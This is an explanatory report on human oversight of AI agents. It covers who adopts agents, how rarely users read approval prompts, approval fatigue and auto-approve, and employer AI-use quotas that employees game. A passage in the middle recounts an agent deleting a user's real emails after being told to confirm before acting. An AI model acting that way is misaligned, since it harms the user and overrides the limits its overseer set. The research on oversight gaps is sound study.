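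The gap between men's and women's use of AI varies by tool and may be shrinking. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) found in Danish data from 2023 that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. By February 2026, equal shares of American men and women (44%) used ChatGPT for any purpose (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). More men than women still used Copilot (22% to 13%) and Claude (9% to 4%). Pew asked about chatbots, so the gap in agent use could be larger or smaller.

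*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examined agent use across occupations through agent configuration files on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Adoption depended more on whether current AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks than on its wages or required education. Many people who decline may therefore have nothing suitable to delegate.

Others decline for reasons that have little to do with the technology's usefulness. In earlier research by Humlum and Vestergaard, reported by Chicago Booth, 50% to 60% of Danish workers who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took did not intend to use it. Telling workers about the likely time savings changed their beliefs but not their behavior. Only 10% gave fear of replacement as a reason, and employers' policies seemed to be a bigger obstacle.

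### Are people who know less about AI keener on it?

Nothing so far suggests that volunteers understand AI badly, but *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) gives a reason to worry that they might. In cross-country data and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. The paper attributes this to their being more likely to see AI as magical, not to a belief that AI is more capable or more ethical. If the same held for agents, the people most eager to use them would be among the least likely to recognize a mistake.

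In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalyzed one of these studies, which gave 401 people a 17-question test about AI and asked how often they used five kinds of tool. He reproduced the overall link between lower scores and greater use, but found that it came mostly from image generators, design services, health apps and productivity tools. His model predicts that 50% of people with very low scores and 82% of people with very high scores had never used a given tool of this sort. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the figures were 27% and 35%, and the link with test scores was statistically significant with one set of controls but not with another. The low scorers had mainly tried more kinds of tool, and did not necessarily use any of them heavily.

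The finding therefore holds only in a narrower form, and for text-based AI it is weak. Both papers cover people's general willingness to use AI products, but neither covers agents. At work, who gets an agent also depends on their employer, their job title and whether their tasks are suitable, and these factors tend to favor educated people. But a graduate can still know very little about how language models fail. It would be unwise to assume either that volunteers are naive about AI or that their qualifications protect them.

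### Leaders and staff disagree about AI

Employees who review their employers on Glassdoor list pros and cons separately. Chris Martin, an economist at Glassdoor, counted mentions of AI in each. In 2019, 81% of mentions were purely positive; in 2026, 43% were positive and 53% negative (Merchant, *Why office workers are turning against AI*, 2026). Company leaders were the most positive group, at 67%, and insurance claims adjusters were the most negative, with 98% of their comments among the cons (Allwork.Space, *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women*, 2026). Software architects and product managers tended to be positive, while accountants, customer service staff and IT workers were highly critical.

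Some of the critics were already checking AI output. One anonymous reviewer quoted in Claims Journal (2026) complains of spending 15 to 20 minutes correcting AI's mistakes "because supervisors don't verify anything". This is only one complaint, but it suggests a plausible reason why leaders and staff might form different opinions of the same tool, which is that leaders see the work after somebody has corrected it. Merchant adds that bosses are less likely to get into trouble for errors in what AI writes for them, while an accountant has to answer for the figures.

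Leaders also do different jobs from their staff, which could explain much of the gap. *Positional Technology* (Keum and Wang, 2026), another analysis of Glassdoor reviews, addresses this by comparing people in the same company, year and occupation. Senior employees still wrote about AI more often and more favorably than junior ones. Keum and Wang argue that this is because senior people decide how to use AI and can keep its benefits, while junior people have to accept those decisions. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

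Reviewers who criticize AI do not always distrust its output. Of the detailed criticisms in Martin's analysis, 20% were about AI replacing workers, and 14% objected to employers forcing people to use AI. Someone who thinks an agent works well can resent it because that makes it a threat to their job. The percentages describe comments about AI on Glassdoor, where people with a grievance may be more likely to write a review, so the opinions of all claims adjusters are probably less extreme.

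### Who opts in and who opts out

The most reliable evidence about who chooses to work with AI agents concerns people's circumstances. Workers who frequently use AI tend to have senior positions, good pay, tasks that suit the tools, and colleagues and managers who favor AI. Younger workers use chatbots more, but there is little evidence on the age of people who choose agents. None of this proves that pay or rank leads people to volunteer. Jones (2026) notes in Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that users are more likely to have had good jobs already.

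People who opt out are harder to describe, because surveys that measure only use group together non-users with very different reasons. They include a claims adjuster who has found too many mistakes in AI output, a clerk whose employer forbids chatbots, and an engineer who is content with an older tool. Of these three, only the adjuster has shown the kind of skepticism an overseer needs.

These studies don't show whether volunteers trust agents too much, or whether the people who decline would supervise them better, because none counted how many of an agent's mistakes either group caught. Volunteers may know the tools' weaknesses from long use. Those who decline may be good at finding errors, or may only be short of time.

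A workforce could become keener on AI simply because of who leaves, which may give employers fewer critics to choose from in future. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) cites Gallup data showing that American workers who do not use AI are significantly more likely to be laid off, especially in technology. Not using AI may not be the cause, since non-users may work in weaker companies or more vulnerable jobs. On Glassdoor, people who praised AI were 47% less likely to apply for another job after posting their review.

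## How closely do willing users check their agents?

People who keep using a coding agent tend to give it more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude run on full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Claude Code still asked for permission by default at the time, so these users had turned on auto-approve themselves. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

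### Has checking lapsed or moved?

Anthropic thinks experienced users are more likely to have changed how they check their agents than to have stopped checking. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If the owner of the blog turns off the prompts but follows the log, and stops the agent when it opens the live site, she has supervised it better than an owner who approves forty commands without reading them. Experienced users may instead have turned off the prompts after months without trouble and stopped checking, which would let through mistakes that a prompt would have exposed. The rise in interruptions counts against this explanation, since people who never look have little reason to interrupt.

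But only some interruptions stop a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their cause. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had enough help already (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Nobody counted the mistakes that users let pass, so the records don't show what share of mistakes users catch.

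Longer turns also give users more to interrupt. In Anthropic's study of expertise, agents took five actions per instruction from novices and 12 per instruction from experts. If the same numbers held for new and experienced users, new users' five interruptions per 100 turns would be five in 500 actions, or 1%, and experienced users' nine per 100 turns would be nine in 1,200, or 0.75%. Experienced users would then interrupt nearly twice as often per turn but less often per action.

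The use of auto-approve could have doubled even if no one changed their habits. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, auto-approvers make up 20 of the 50 who remain, or 40%. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day and is unlikely to be typical. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Its records also cover both volunteers and people whose employers expect them to use Claude Code, and the latter might turn off the approval prompts only to get through the work faster.

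Whether experienced users watch their agents matters for policy. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it may still be right. Such a rule would mainly slow experienced users down if they already watch their agents. If they don't, the rule might be the only thing that makes them check, unless they approve every action without looking.

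The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched their agents work. Most looked at an agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to, and they relied on crude signs of trouble, such as a run that was taking unusually long. They usually gave agents small tasks, which left little to watch. In a survey of 203 developers a year later (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*), 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Developers may watch more now that agents do longer tasks, or the difference may arise because it is easier to tick a box about watching than to describe it to an interviewer.

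Wu and colleagues also checked whether developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with other safeguards. They compared autonomy in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with the use of ten safeguards, and found no significant link in any of the 110 pairs. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did tend to approve actions without close review more often, in 48 of the 77 pairs tested for this. These results make it seem less likely that developers have merely moved their checking elsewhere, but they don't rule it out, because safeguards such as restricted access are different from watching an agent work.

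Developers step in more often because an agent is off track than because it is about to do something dangerous. In the same survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may just be rarer. But a developer who mostly watches for a wrong approach could miss a harmful command that is part of an otherwise sound approach.

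### What a 93% approval rate can show

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post on how it built auto mode. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, and a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them, so these high rates don't prove that nobody reads the prompts.

Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful. A user who refuses exactly those ten approves 99%. A user who approves 93% refuses 70 requests, which may include all ten harmful ones or none. Someone who refuses 7% of requests at random would on average stop 7% of the harmful ones. The approval rate therefore says nothing about the catch rate unless harmful requests outnumber refusals. When they do, it sets an upper limit:

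highest possible catch rate = share of requests refused / share of requests that are harmful

| Harmful requests per 1,000 | Highest possible catch rate at 93% approval | Highest possible catch rate at 97% approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 70 | 100% | 43% |
| 140 | 50% | 21% |

The lowest possible catch rate is zero in every row. Nobody has published the share of Claude Code prompts that are harmful. According to the Anthropic study of autonomy, only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public API, through which other companies run their own agents, appeared to be irreversible. That is an imperfect proxy for harm, since an irreversible action such as sending an email can be harmless and some harmful actions can be reversed. Still, if harmful prompts are about that rare, approval rates of 93% and 97% are each consistent with users catching every harmful prompt or catching none.

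The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have grown more tired of prompts, or Claude may have made fewer requests that they wanted to refuse. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. They may read plans more carefully than prompts, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, and a draft plan gives users more to object to than a command to run the tests.

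To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This difference is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

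This is a measured catch rate for one kind of error, but the testers were not volunteers in the sense used here. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully, or may read less carefully after approving thousands of harmless prompts over several months. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, because it was arguing for letting software review actions instead.

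People did better when unwanted actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action stopped these seven 60% of the time, and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. Plain descriptions of each action may have helped them as much as the frequency of unwanted actions did. Some unrequested actions were also welcome. Thirty of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would be glad of, but 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

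Another group in Yan's experiment could write a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked them about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time, so wanting to make the decision themselves evidently did not mean they wanted to examine it.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even when users read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 cases, the user had turned on auto-approve. Those cases are 28% of all the reports, but Claude Code users turn on auto-approve in 20% to 40% of sessions,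 so the 28% doesn't show that auto-approve is riskier.

### Do users know how carefully they check?

Many users believe they read permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at anything unexpected. Such selective checking would be a sensible way to supervise, because a user who approves every request to read a file without checking it, but studies every deletion, could approve 97% of prompts and still catch most of the dangerous ones.

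The testers who approved a clearly dangerous command are a reason to doubt such accounts, although they were not the people who gave them. There is a similar contrast between what developers say about their settings and what they do. In a Stack Overflow (2026) survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. Yet according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some people may do both, for instance by turning off the checks only inside a sandbox.

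METR's 2025 trial shows how wrong people can be about their own work. AI slowed its 16 experienced developers down by 19% across 246 tasks, yet they believed it had made them faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the trial is no guide to how much time agents save now. But the developers' mistake is still relevant to how well users can judge their own checking, because it is probably easier to notice how long a task took than how carefully one read a prompt.

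Trust may partly explain careless checking. In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, according to a summary by Wu and colleagues. Willing users presumably have more confidence in AI than people who avoid it, so this is a reason to worry about them in particular. However, the confident workers may have used AI for easier tasks, which need less thought. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, and METR's trial showed that self-reports can be wrong.

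Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who check their agents less may run into more problems, and so be more aware of them.

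### Checking the finished code

A user who ignores the prompts may still plan to catch mistakes by reviewing the finished code. About half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said that they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance, so reviewing code and reviewing actions appear to be separate habits. The owner of the blog might read the migration script and find the line that drops accented letters, but if the agent deleted the old database with a one-off command, the finished code may not show it. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

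Users also have too much code to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose saved changes grew from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines a minute. At that rate, this developer would need about 4 to 17 hours a week to read everything once, before testing or correcting any of it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents write.

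The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often trusted the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The fruit fly analysis would have passed such tests, because its numbers were within tolerance. The developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

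Experienced users know that this leaves gaps. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for input, reports a survey of 21 such users. The most common worry, which 13 of them shared, was subtle bugs that pass review. Eleven still wanted the agent to check in at key milestones rather than more often. This is a reasonable compromise if the milestones come before anything irreversible. In the blog example, one check before the agent touches the old database would be more useful than twenty while it writes the script.

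### Several agents at once

So far, only a minority of users divide their attention among several agents. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by jellyfishresearch, reports that 84% of Claude Code users in its data never ran more than two agents at once during a 30-day period, 11% peaked at three, and 5% reached four or more. The data do not show whether any of these agents started others, so people may be supervising more agents than these figures suggest. In the Stack Overflow survey, 68% of respondents preferred a single agent to more complicated arrangements.

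Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who often run agents in parallel, most commonly three at a time. They typically started a second agent while waiting for the first. This makes good use of the wait, but it takes up time they might have spent watching the first agent work. They reported failing to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and losing track of which session was working on what.

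A simple model shows how quickly this reduces the chance of seeing a mistake. Suppose that a developer looks at each agent for two minutes in turn, and that a mistake is visible for one minute before it becomes irreversible. With *k* agents, where *k* is at least two, a full round takes 2*k* minutes. The developer sees the mistake if it begins while they are looking at that agent or in the minute before, so

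P(looks in time) = 3 / 2*k*

The chance falls from 75% with two agents to 50% with three and 25% with six. An alert when an agent needs attention would improve it, but only for problems the alert can detect.

Long and colleagues built a tool of this sort, with a planning screen, a log for each agent and a dashboard showing which agents were waiting. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised about one more agent at the busiest moment and spent less effort keeping track. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The trial did not establish whether they caught a larger or smaller share of the agents' errors. If the share stayed the same while output rose by 63%, missed errors per hour would also have risen by 63%.

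### The deleted inbox

Even an AI safety expert who is watching an agent can fail to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab (Fortune, 2026), was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to help manage her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking. Screenshots described by Krebs on Security (2026) show her ordering it to stop by instant message, but nothing she typed on her phone could stop it. She had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb," she said.

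Yue was a volunteer. She was watching the agent and recognized its mistake as it happened, but she couldn't stop it until she reached her computer, and an agent can delete many emails in that time. Closer attention would not have helped much, but a stop button on her phone or a limit enforced by the software might have. Yan likewise points out that an agent may still be able to do what an instruction in ordinary words forbids.

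Yue had been fairly cautious, although PC Gamer blamed a "rookie error" in its headline. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks. This is a sensible way to start, and careful people generally come to trust new tools this way. But she had only learned how the agent behaved on the test inbox, and when she moved it to her real one, she was relying on a written request to keep her messages safe.

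## What do workers do when AI use is compulsory?

Yue chose to use OpenClaw, but many workers have less say because their employer requires them to use AI or tracks how often they use it. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many workers this affects. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* reports a September 2025 survey by the website AI Resume Builder, in which 58% of 1,295 companies required some of their employees to use AI tools. The share of workers under a mandate could be far lower, because the figure counts a company that requires AI use in one department the same as one that requires it of everybody.

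Some employers say only that they expect workers to use AI. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation". Other employers tie AI use to career advancement. According to IT Brew, a leaked memo showed that the consulting firm Accenture had linked AI use to eligibility for promotion. The news site The Information reported that Meta would evaluate developers partly on their AI use, but a Meta spokesperson said that reviews depend on the impact of the tools, not on how much people use them.

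Other employers set quotas, requiring employees to use a specific number of tokens or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a November Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, about three quarters of a word. Employees without a quota may still know that their AI use is being tracked. Weeks's *Inside tokenmaxxing* names JPMorgan, KPMG, Meta and Amazon among the companies that monitor their staff's AI activity.

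### What a usage count leaves out

Suppose a developer has to move her company's blog to PostgreSQL, and her employer counts how many times a week she runs an agent. She could game the measure by having the agent summarize the same file every morning. She could avoid the tool and write the migration script by hand. She could let the agent do the move and approve whatever it produces. Or she could read the agent's script critically and find the line that drops accented letters.

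Her employer's count would go up unless she avoided the tool, and it would be the same whether or not she found the faulty line. A count of tokens might even make approval look better, because a run she stops after two minutes uses fewer tokens than one she lets finish. But a token target doesn't always discourage checking, since some ways of checking, such as asking a second agent to review the script, also use tokens.

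A target can also use up the time that checking needs. If a developer has *T* minutes a week for agent work, starts *n* runs, and needs *s* minutes to start each one, then

checking time per run = *T* / *n* − *s*

A worker who has 600 minutes a week and needs five minutes to start each run can spend 25 minutes checking each of 20 runs. If the target is 60 runs, the worker has five minutes to check each one, and if it is 120, there is no time left for checking.

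Gaming the target could do less damage than complying honestly. Suppose the developer reaches 60 runs with her usual 20 real ones and 40 pointless ones, which take a minute each and need no checking. She still has (600 − 100 − 40) / 20 = 23 minutes to check each real run. A colleague who finds 60 real jobs for the agent has five minutes to check each one.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence on gaming AI-use requirements comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, University of Hong Kong, 2026), a study of a large Chinese medical device maker given the pseudonym MedTech Corp. On 1 March 2025, the company gave its roughly 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required every employee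 in this group to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees received a formal warning the first time they missed the target and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

Gong and colleagues had the text and time of every query. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. People who consulted it only when they needed to would be unlikely to have stopped at the same number. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption at a Leading Medical Device Firm*, an earlier case note (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), reports that the warning applied only below 180 queries, which means many employees did slightly more than they had to. Use also rose late in the month, from about 3% of the month's queries on each early working day to 7% to 8% on each of the last few.

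The researchers classed 31% of the queries as repeated or off-task. A repeated query exactly duplicated one the same employee had already submitted that month. A language model identified the off-task queries, meaning those that were personal or unrelated to work, and its labels agreed well with those of human judges. The 31% is only a rough measure of gaming, because an employee may repeat a question hoping for a better answer, and a pointless question resubmitted with one word changed doesn't count as a repeat.

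After three months of complaints about the time this took, headquarters halved the target.

| Among employees who used the assistant that month | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than 10% over the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

This comparison alone doesn't prove that the lower target improved matters, because employees might have found better uses for the assistant over time anyway. But headquarters had announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches waited for confirmation before they told their staff. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched between August and December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. In any month, therefore, Gong and colleagues could compare branches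 that had switched with branches that had not:

effect = change in branches that switched − change in branches that did not

Suppose the average employee in one branch submits 100 queries in June and 65 in July, after the switch, while the average in a branch that has not switched falls from 100 to 95. Judging by the second branch, queries would probably have fallen by five anyway, so the estimated effect of the switch is −35 − (−5) = −30. The actual analysis makes this comparison across all employees and months, and allows for lasting differences between individuals.

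The method works only if the two sets of branches would have changed in the same way without the switch. Their trends before the switch were similar, and neither staff characteristics nor earlier AI use predicted when a branch would switch. Branches that switched had used the assistant somewhat more beforehand (88 queries per employee a month, against 67), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

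Lowering the target cut use by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29. Work-related queries fell by about three, which is not statistically significant, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 12 to a rise of about six. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the sales staff, the only group whose individual results the researchers could see. The salespeople may have had more time to sell, used the assistant better or avoided the end-of-month rush, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

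Employees who had tried the assistant before it was required also submitted fewer repeated and off-task queries once the target fell. The quota had evidently led some of these volunteers to pad their numbers too. A company that wants to know how volunteers behave should therefore look at records from before it set a target.

Both targets were compulsory, so the study estimates the effect of a lower quota, not of having no quota. Gong and colleagues did not observe whether employees used or checked the assistant's answers. The assistant was a chatbot, so a pointless query could do less harm than a pointless agent run.

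### The case for making people use AI

The same study contains the best argument for mandates. The share of employees who had tried the assistant rose from 14.8% to 46% in April and reached 59.1% by the end of June. Some would have tried it anyway, since it was only a month old when the mandate began, and there was no exempt branch to compare them with. But such a large rise in one month is hard to explain without the mandate. The assistant was also useful for some of their work. For example, Gong and colleagues describe a salesperson who could prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. Many of the Danish workers whom Humlum and Vestergaard studied did not plan to use ChatGPT even though they expected it to save time, so voluntary adoption may be slow.

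Employers also require AI use to find out whether the licenses are worth the money. Roy Akerman of the security company Silverfort told IT Brew that mandates encourage people to use the approved versions of AI tools. Mandates may also help with oversight, because people can hardly learn how a tool tends to fail if they never use it.

This argument depends on people using the tool for real work. An employee who pastes in the same question 60 times on the last day of the month learns little about the tool's weaknesses. Gong and colleagues describe first use as an experiment with the tool, not a sign that it has become part of someone's job. By the end of June, 41% of employees had still not submitted a query, despite the threat of a fine.

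### Gamed leaderboards and spending caps

Technology companies had similar trouble with employees "tokenmaxxing", or using as many AI tokens as possible. Amazon employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial internal leaderboard called Kirorank, which the company dropped in May 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who wasted tokens to meet usage metrics.

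These reports show that gaming happens, but not how common it is. For *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 corporate customers. They concluded that the widely reported responses at Meta and Uber were overstated, and that the other organizations did not have the poor incentives behind those responses.

Even a moderate amount of gaming would distort the records that a safety case might use. Suppose a company cites 10,000 supervised agent runs without a serious incident. If 31% of them were pointless, as at MedTech, only 6,900 would provide evidence of how the agent and its overseers handle real work. Pointless requests are also likely to be easy and harmless, so they would raise the approval rate without any change in how well people oversee the agent.

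During 2026 several large companies stopped rewarding heavy AI use, and some started to limit it. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reports that Uber used up its annual AI coding budget by April and capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool, and that Walmart capped the use of its own agent. In August, Microsoft told engineers that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for" and introduced limits (Moore, *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*, 2026). By then Meta had also dropped or scaled back its leaderboard, according to LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026). Only 19% of the people LeadDev surveyed considered tokenmaxxing effective.

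The companies pulled back mainly because of cost. A consultant at Bain & Company said in July that her clients' token bills had been doubling almost every other month, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). None of these companies is reported to have changed course because employees were missing agents' errors, and employees are no more rewarded for catching errors under a spending cap than they were under a leaderboard. The retreat was also incomplete, as Databricks still gave its engineers an unlimited AI budget in June.

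In Amazon's October guidance for software engineers, senior engineer Terk Terkowitz calls counting tokens or lines of code a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity. If AI doesn't help with an engineer's work, he writes, "that is a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document why and tell their manager. This gives skeptical engineers some protection, at least on paper. But Amazon is keeping its adoption metrics, which Terkowitz says still correlate well with the results that matter. He advises managers to find out why the lightest users on a team use AI so little, and whether the heaviest users are producing more to match. He doesn't suggest also asking the heaviest users how they check the output.

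### Avoiding the company's tools

The figure journalists cite most often for avoidance comes from WalkMe, which sells software to help employees use their employer's other software and so gains if companies believe their staff are ignoring expensive tools. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,750 people (2,050 office workers and 1,700 senior leaders) at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. According to the press release, *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task manually at least once in the past 30 days. Another 33% had not used AI at all.

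The figure is compatible with heavy use of AI, because it counts anyone who bypassed AI "at least once". If someone has 77 tasks a month that would suit AI, and has a 1% chance of doing each one by hand, the chance of bypassing AI at least once is 1 − 0.99^77 = 54%. More than half of the workers in the survey did use AI every week. The main report is also less specific than the press release, and says that over half of workers abandon their "enterprise tools", which might include ordinary software.

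The survey does not show that these workers were defying an order, either. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) has a headline about 80% of workers refusing "adoption mandates", but that figure combines everyone who had skipped AI once with everyone who had never used it. Lichtenberg also reports that WalkMe did not regard the people who had never used AI as resisting it. They had the least training and support, and their employers had not reached them.

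Workers gave practical reasons for avoiding AI. For instance, 37% skipped it because it interrupted their work and required them to move data by hand. Since 45% had used AI tools their employer had not approved, some who bypassed the company's tool may have turned to another one. That could be worse for oversight than doing the work without AI, because the employer may have no log of what the other tool did.

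Some people avoid AI while appearing to accept it. Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School call this "symbolic adoption" (Dunham, 2026, *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*). They think AI threatens capable people's sense of what they are good at. In one of their examples, a recruiter's AI system draws up the shortlist, does the first evaluations and recommends whom to advance, until she wonders what her own expertise is for. Article 14 of the AI Act would rely on her to reject a bad ranking. She may be a poor overseer if she no longer believes her judgment matters, or a very attentive one if she wants to prove that it does.

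### One tool, two managers

How managers introduce a tool may matter as much as whether they require it. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Employees who had to use AI said it had stripped their work of meaning, and they became less motivated to learn new skills. Karunakaran has said a mandate may raise productivity at first, but employees later feel devalued and find ways to comply mindlessly.

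The researchers also spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm. The divisions did the same kind of legal work and were alike in size, pay and promotion. Both had the same license for LawBot, the researchers' name for a tool that drafts contracts and nondisclosure agreements. One manager presented LawBot to the paralegals as a way to produce documents faster. They used it for the tasks they already had, and reported feeling like "just another cog in the machine". The other manager asked the paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. These paralegals began to use LawBot for legal research and case analysis, and asked to attend strategy meetings with the attorneys. They used it 58% more than the paralegals in the first division and experimented with it 70% more.

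The difference between the divisions shouldn't be attributed entirely to the manager's questions. The study compares two sets of management practices, each in a single division, and neither paralegals nor managers were randomly assigned. The second manager may have been better at the job or had more curious staff. The second division also received formal training, weekly lunches where staff shared what they had learned, sessions with the vendor, mentoring and time set aside to explore. Karunakaran says that without such support, employees would have seen the promise of better work as "cheap talk".

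It suggests that people can learn different things when they are given a target for using AI than when they are invited to try it, though it doesn't compare compulsory and voluntary use either. A paralegal who tries LawBot on many kinds of work will probably encounter more of its mistakes than one who only uses it to draft standard agreements. She may not catch more of them, however, since enthusiasm could make her more trusting. The 58% and 70% figures measure use and experimentation, not how carefully anyone read a contract.

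### Approving and checking

The evidence that workers who are required to use AI approve its output without reading it comes mostly from individual remarks. Big Technology quotes an Amazon employee who feared a poor performance rating for not using AI to write documents when teammates did. An Amazon product manager said that a written document is "basically just a box to check now". In September, Lütke complained that some Shopify workers were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to review. It is reasonable to suspect that the senders had not read them closely. But people who use AI by choice can also send code they haven't read, so none of this shows that requiring AI use was the cause.

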